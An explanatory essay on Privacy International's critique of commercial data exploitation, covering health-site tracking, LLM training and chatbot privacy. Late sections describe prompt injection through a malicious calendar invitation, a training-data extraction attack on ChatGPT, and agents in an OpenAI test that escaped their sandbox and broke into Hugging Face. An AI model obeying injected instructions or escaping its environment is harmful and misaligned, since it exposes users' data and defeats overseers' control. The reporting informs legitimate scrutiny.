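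Cookies affected far more people than the tests did. According to the CNIL's *Health data and use of cookies*, Doctissimo placed an advertising cookie as soon as a visitor arrived, and two more after the visitor clicked "Refuse all". The CNIL put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. It also found that Doctissimo had no proper agreement with an advertising company that shared responsibility for selling its advertising space.

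The CNIL found no breach of the duty to inform visitors, so PI did not win on every point. The CNIL also did not fine Doctissimo for selling test answers. It closed the case because the company had already corrected the breaches. In *Complaint against Doctissimo*, PI calls the fine small relative to the company's revenue, but accepts that it partly reflects Doctissimo's cooperation.

### Tracking on health sites since 2019

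More recent studies cover different sites and count different things, so none can show whether PI's figure of three quarters has fallen. The most useful one for Europe is *Analyzing Third-Party Data Leaks on EU Healthcare Websites* (March 2026) by Rajapaksha, Heino and colleagues, who tested 480 hospital and medical centre websites, 20 in each of 24 EU countries. Without the visitor's consent, 60.2% of the sites sent the addresses of visited pages to a third party. Of the 399 sites with a search box, 58.9% sent out what the visitor typed into it, which could be the name of a disease or a symptom.

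Google received page addresses from 230 of the 480 sites. Some of the other recipients, such as the analytics services Matomo and Siteimprove, have a good reputation for privacy, so the totals overstate the advertising problem. The study did not cover the UK, but French sites did worse than German ones, as in 2019. The researchers counted 17 cases of a third party receiving page addresses from the 20 French sites and 11 from the 20 German ones.

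These results resemble earlier ones. In 2021, Wesselkamp and colleagues found that 62% of 385 medical websites collected data before visitors consented. ITPro's *ICO concerned by mass health data-sharing with advertisers* reports that 79% of the 100 health sites in a 2019 Financial Times investigation let other companies track visitors without explicit consent, though the newspaper had chosen prominent sites, which tend to carry more advertising.

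Siegle, Pobiruchin and Zowalla (2025) found a lower figure in *Analysis of web tracking and geolocation of German-language health websites*. They visited about 207,000 sites in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and up to 18.93% set unnecessary cookies without explicit consent. Their sample includes a huge number of sites that few people visit, whereas PI looked only at popular pages, so both results could be right even if nothing changed between the studies.

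The clearest sign that health sites have cut back on tracking comes from the US, where regulators warned roughly 130 healthcare providers about it in 2023. In *PixelConfig*, Ghani, Vekaria and Shafiq (2026) used archived web pages to reconstruct how health sites had set up Meta Pixel between 2017 and 2024. After the warnings, fewer sites used a feature that collects names, email addresses and other details from forms, but 47.8% of the health sites in the 2024 data still used it. Meta also introduced a restricted mode that is supposed to shorten the page address to the site's domain. It covered 34.3% of the health sites in 2024, up from 15.6% a year earlier.

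Even in restricted mode, the pixel can reveal which page someone visited. On the website of Ohio State University's medical centre, it shortened the page's address as intended but also sent Meta a scrambled version of the full address. Meta could identify the page by scrambling known addresses in the same way and looking for a match. On Healthgrades, a directory of doctors, the pixel reported clicks on buttons labelled "schizophrenia" and "autism". A mental health provider had set up a tracking event called "PTSD Quiz". Meta could infer from the name that a particular visitor had used the quiz, but the name doesn't show that Meta received anyone's answers.

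Public exposure and regulatory pressure have stopped some of the worst leaks, including the one from the NHS test. Routine tracking of people who look up health problems is still common, and the European studies give little reason to think it has shrunk much since 2019.

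## How the critique applies to AI models, chatbots and agents

PI linked data exploitation to AI five years before ChatGPT came out, in evidence it sent to a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence on 6 September 2017. Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben (2017), in *Submission of evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee*, warned that products such as smart home appliances were "often built for data exploitation". They added that people often had no idea companies were using their data to train AI.

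Much of the evidence concerns inference. The two wrote that AI could "derive the intimate from the available", a phrase they took from the law professor Ryan Calo. One example was a model that used Facebook Likes to tell gay men from straight men in 88% of cases. (That figure is how often the model picks correctly when given one gay man and one straight man. Because most men are straight, many of the men it identified as gay in a whole population would be straight.) They wrote that PI was not against AI but wanted rules on the data that goes into these systems, the data that comes out, and their use in important decisions about people.

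PI's critique fits chatbots less neatly than smart fridges, because PI had complained that public debate focused on data people knowingly disclose, and chatbot users knowingly type in nearly everything. But they can't see what the company does with it afterwards.

Few of Hosein's own statements about AI are on record. He hosts *Technology Pill*, the podcast of Privacy International (PI). A March 2026 episode covers companies that train chatbots on a dead person's data, and in a later one, PI staff discuss how AI has changed their work. The published notes list guests, topics and links but contain no argument about AI attributed to Hosein, so PI's positions on AI are best credited to the organisation.

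### Scraping text to train models

A large language model (LLM) learns to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. Developers get much of this text by scraping, which means using programs that visit web pages and copy their contents. In *Large language models and data protection* (2024), Privacy International objects that the copied text includes personal data, and that the people who wrote it neither knew of this use nor agreed to it.

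The developers mostly don't dispute the facts. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers. Five acknowledged training on public web data, and two of those, OpenAI and Meta, acknowledged that the data may include personal information.

PI argues that legitimate interests is the only GDPR ground that could cover scraping for training, and that indiscriminate scraping fails the test, partly because nobody who posted something before 2022 would have expected this use. *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, from the UK regulator, the ICO, also treats legitimate interests as the only valid basis, but leaves developers a chance to show that they meet it. Sensitive data is a harder problem for developers, because scrapers inevitably collect posts about illness and religion, and using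 such data requires meeting extra conditions. Civil society groups told the ICO they could hardly see how a developer would ever meet those conditions.

The European Data Protection Board took a middle position in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A developer can rely on legitimate interests, but regulators must examine each case and ask, among other things, whether people could reasonably have expected the use. A developer can improve its chances by leaving out certain sites or letting people object beforehand. In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused in urgent proceedings to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Amnesty International's *Global* (2026) is closer to PI's position, calling generative AI systems built on scraped data "unlawful by design".

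Training also differs from the profiling that PI complained about in 2018. Experian sells data from its entries on individual people, and an LLM has no such entries. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and the developer rarely cares who wrote any given sentence. Removing one person's posts would barely change the result, which is Viljoen's point about populations again. Calling training exploitation therefore requires a different argument from the complaint about being watched or sorted. It would have to rest on the serious complaint that developers took something valuable from millions of people without asking.

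The finished model, however, is a very good profiling tool. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Robin Staab and colleagues had LLMs guess traits such as location, income and sex from Reddit users' comments, and the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. PI's 2017 evidence warned about this kind of profiling, which no longer requires a specialist research team.

### Memorised data and deletion

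LLMs sometimes reproduce training text word for word, which PI calls "regurgitation". Milad Nasr and colleagues demonstrated this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began printing passages from its training data. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some with names, phone numbers and email addresses. This was a deliberate attack, so the experiment didn't measure how often ordinary users see other people's personal details.

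Developers try to prevent such leaks. For example, King and colleagues report that Anthropic says it trains its models not to repeat personal data from their training data. This makes disclosure less likely but doesn't remove the data.

Correcting an error is harder still. A company can correct a wrong date of birth in a database, but a model has no such entry to change. The developer can retrain the model without the offending text, but doing so for each request costs far too much. It can also adjust the model to suppress the fact, which may not work, or filter the output. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure. OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date and could only block it, along with other information about the same person.

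Privacy International concluded from problems like this that the major generative models cannot uphold people's rights under UK law, and it repeated that assessment in *From chatbots to adbots* (2024). That looks right for correcting and deleting data inside a model, but it is too sweeping for data stored outside the model, since many services now let users view and delete what the chatbot has saved about them.

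Whether those rights apply to the model itself depends on whether it contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in July 2024 that LLMs don't store any. The European Data Protection Board rejected that as a general rule. Under its opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. Regulators can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the training data or even the model.

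The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already used that last remedy, making three companies delete both the personal data they trained on and the algorithms they built with it. As of King and colleagues' 2025 study, it had taken no privacy action against a large LLM developer.

### What developers do with conversations

Web scraping collects what people chose to publish. Developers have already used most of the good English text on the web, so they also want people's private conversations with chatbots.

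King and colleagues examined what developers allow themselves to do with chats. They collected 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including privacy policies, sub-policies and help pages, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

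The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker than for the others. Its written policies did not address this, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface, and their comparison table lists Amazon as "Not Specified". Anthropic had been the exception until it announced in August 2025 that it would train on chats unless users opted out. Meta offered no clear way to opt out.

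Some other findings:

- Every developer appeared to keep at least some chat data indefinitely. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if a user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise.
- Four of the six appeared to train on chats from children. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, and Microsoft said it left their data out.
- Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training.
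- Business customers were usually exempt from training by default, while ordinary consumers had to opt out.

Human reviewers may also read chats. Google warned users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person.

The study shows what companies reserve the right to do, which may be more than they do. It also covers American policies, and European users have stronger rights. But it supports PI's complaint about purpose limitation better than PI's own writing does. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has not obviously agreed to let the company train its next model on the question, and a default setting that allows this is poor evidence of consent.

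Default settings for AI training have continued to change. In July 2026, Google said it would train on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they opt out. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) argues that training now matters less than whether a chat can shape the system's picture of the user and what else the company can do with that picture.

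### Advertising in chatbots

In a June 2024 article, Privacy International (PI) argued that generative AI would not take over the world because surveillance capitalism already had. PI reasoned that chatbots are expensive to run, that subscriptions had not done much for online news, and that selling only to other businesses would not suit Google and Meta, whose products are built around consumers. It predicted that companies would turn to advertising instead, writing, "It's going to be ads." When OpenAI said later that year that it had no current interest in putting ads in ChatGPT, PI advised scepticism.

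PI was right. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US in February 2026, and ScheerPost's *The Next Dark Pattern* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher there, left over the decision. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it would not show ads inside conversations with its chatbot, but it uses those conversations to choose ads elsewhere, so a question about a family holiday might lead to hotel ads in the user's feed. Meta says it excludes chats about health, politics, religion and some other sensitive topics. In August 2026, Axios described Meta, Google and OpenAI as exploring different approaches.

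The same article also doubted that generative AI was much use, calling consumer products disappointing "across the board" and saying executives were struggling to name uses that would justify the spending. Progress in AI has since made this criticism outdated. ChatGPT had 700 million users by August 2025, and by October 2026 PI was worrying about AI agents that could break into other companies' servers. PI's official tone has changed too. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, Privacy International (2025) granted that AI "may achieve considerable positive gains for society" and objected mainly to the "abandon" with which the UK was deploying it.

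PI's two claims are partly linked. It expected subscriptions to disappoint partly because it thought the product was only "decently useful", and people will pay more for something that does more. Schneier (2026), in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, thought it was not yet clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could build profitable businesses on subscriptions. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads. Advertising has arrived, but it isn't the only business model, and a company that relies on subscriptions has less reason to profile its users. It still has a reason to train on their chats. Anthropic's switch to training by default applied to both paying and non-paying individuals.

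The Center for Data Innovation's *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology* (2023) objects more generally that the link between AI and surveillance capitalism is superficial, because many important uses of AI have nothing to do with it. This is a good reply to the claim that AI as such is surveillance, but it doesn't answer PI's narrower claim about consumer chatbots.

Chatbot ads resemble older online ads to varying degrees, depending on how companies choose them. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, distinguishes contextual ads, which are based on the conversation, from targeted ads, which are based on profiling. A chatbot can show a hotel ad to someone who has just asked about Lisbon without using any of that person's history. A company that places ads in its own chatbot also doesn't need real-time bidding. OpenAI says it keeps conversations private from advertisers.

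PI answers that the conversation itself is the problem. Users mention their children's names when asking for gift ideas, or describe a divorce or their depression, and one chat log may hold what trackers used to piece together from many websites. Even a contextual ad can therefore be based on something very private. The advertiser may also be able to infer things it was not told. If an ad appears only in chats about divorce, anyone who clicks on it has probably been discussing one.

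### The sale of Character.AI

A bankruptcy can also show whether a company treats intimate chats as an asset, though the following example is not PI's. Character.AI, which ran a companion service for long conversations with fictional characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026).

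In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), says user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

The chats are therefore part of what the buyer gets. But the price also covers the software, the brand and the user base, so it doesn't show how much the chats are worth. The buyer also needs the chats to run the service, since a companion that lost every past conversation would be of little use to regular users. This is very different from selling records to a broker. But the sale does support one of PI's warnings, that users depend on promises by a company that may later change its policy or, in this case, its owner.

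### Agents with access to accounts and files

AI agents need data beyond their conversations with users. Privacy International (PI) gives the example of Layla, who asks her assistant to book a tapas restaurant she read about last week, invite her book club, and tell her if anyone's journey will take more than an hour. To do that, the assistant needs her browsing history, her contacts and some idea of where her friends will be coming from. Like the Indian borrowers' friends, the book club members were never asked whether their data could be used. In *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* (2025), PI warns that such data, including other people's, may be sent from the phone to a company's servers.

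Chatbots usually get this access through connectors, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to other services. The user connects a service, such as a calendar, and then permits the chatbot to use particular tools, such as those for reading or creating events. In *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* (2025), Privacy International expects that people tired of permission screens will tick the box that always allows access.

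Connectors also make prompt injection, an existing weakness of LLMs, more dangerous. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them. PI describes a security researcher who used a malicious calendar invitation to make a chatbot disclose emails. Anthropic and OpenAI both advised users to monitor their agents, which PI thinks puts the risk on the wrong party. PI is right that this advice defeats much of the purpose of using an agent, since someone who has to watch every step might as well do the task themselves.

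Others share PI's worry. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Minding Mindful Machines* (2025) finds that agents raise greater, and sometimes new, data protection risks. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (2025), MCP began as a way for Claude's desktop app to reach local files and simple tools, but its role is now much broader.

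PI's own test of necessity hardly limits AI agents. An agent that manages someone's diary and email needs access to both, so most of the protection has to come from limits on what the company does with the data afterwards.

Companies differ greatly in how they reuse the data their assistants can access. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* (2025) found that OpenAI used data from connectors for training by default, except for business, team and student accounts. In August 2026, OpenAI added an optional feature that lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses. Apple processes what it can on the device and says its servers use the rest only to answer the request. Apple's system suggests that wide access doesn't have to lead to reuse, though it also limits how much the assistant can remember about its user.

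In October 2026, Privacy International (PI) published *When AI agents act outside their remit* in response to an incident that July. Agents in an OpenAI security test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said they reached a limited amount of private data. PI asks who is accountable when an agent finds a route to its goal that nobody authorised. It notes that under UK law, unauthorised access is a crime only if the person knows it is unauthorised, a requirement that is hard to apply to software.

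This widens PI's concerns considerably. PI defined data exploitation as serving someone's profit or power, but OpenAI had nothing to gain from Hugging Face's private data and apparently did not anticipate the break-in. The incident is better described as a failure of security and control. As in PI's older cases, though, the people whose data the agents could reach had no say in the matter and no way of knowing about it.

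### Reform in the UK and the EU

The British government asked for evidence on data regulation and AI between 15 July and 9 September 2026. The premise, as Crick (2026) explains in *An open call for evidence on UK data regulation and AI*, is that Parliament wrote the existing rules for separate, identifiable decisions about data, while AI increasingly works through supply chains and agents.

Privacy International argues in *PI's response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, published on 25 September, that people lose their rights to see, correct and erase data when a company can no longer tell what personal data it holds. It also criticises the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 for shifting the burden in automated decisions from organisations to individuals. The Act lets organisations fully automate a wider range of important decisions, provided that they inform people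 and let them object, so it is up to the person affected to object.

PI also wants the government to ban some uses of AI, such as live biometric identification, sentiment analysis and behavioural prediction. Behavioural prediction is so broad that a workable ban would have to name particular kinds.

European law may be moving the other way. The proposed Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR to say that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object. It would also allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets if the developer had tried to remove it. DSIT's call for evidence, *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies*, still described the package as a proposal in July 2026. If the package passes as proposed, PI will lose much of its legal argument against scraping in the EU, and people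 will have to find out about training before they can object to it.
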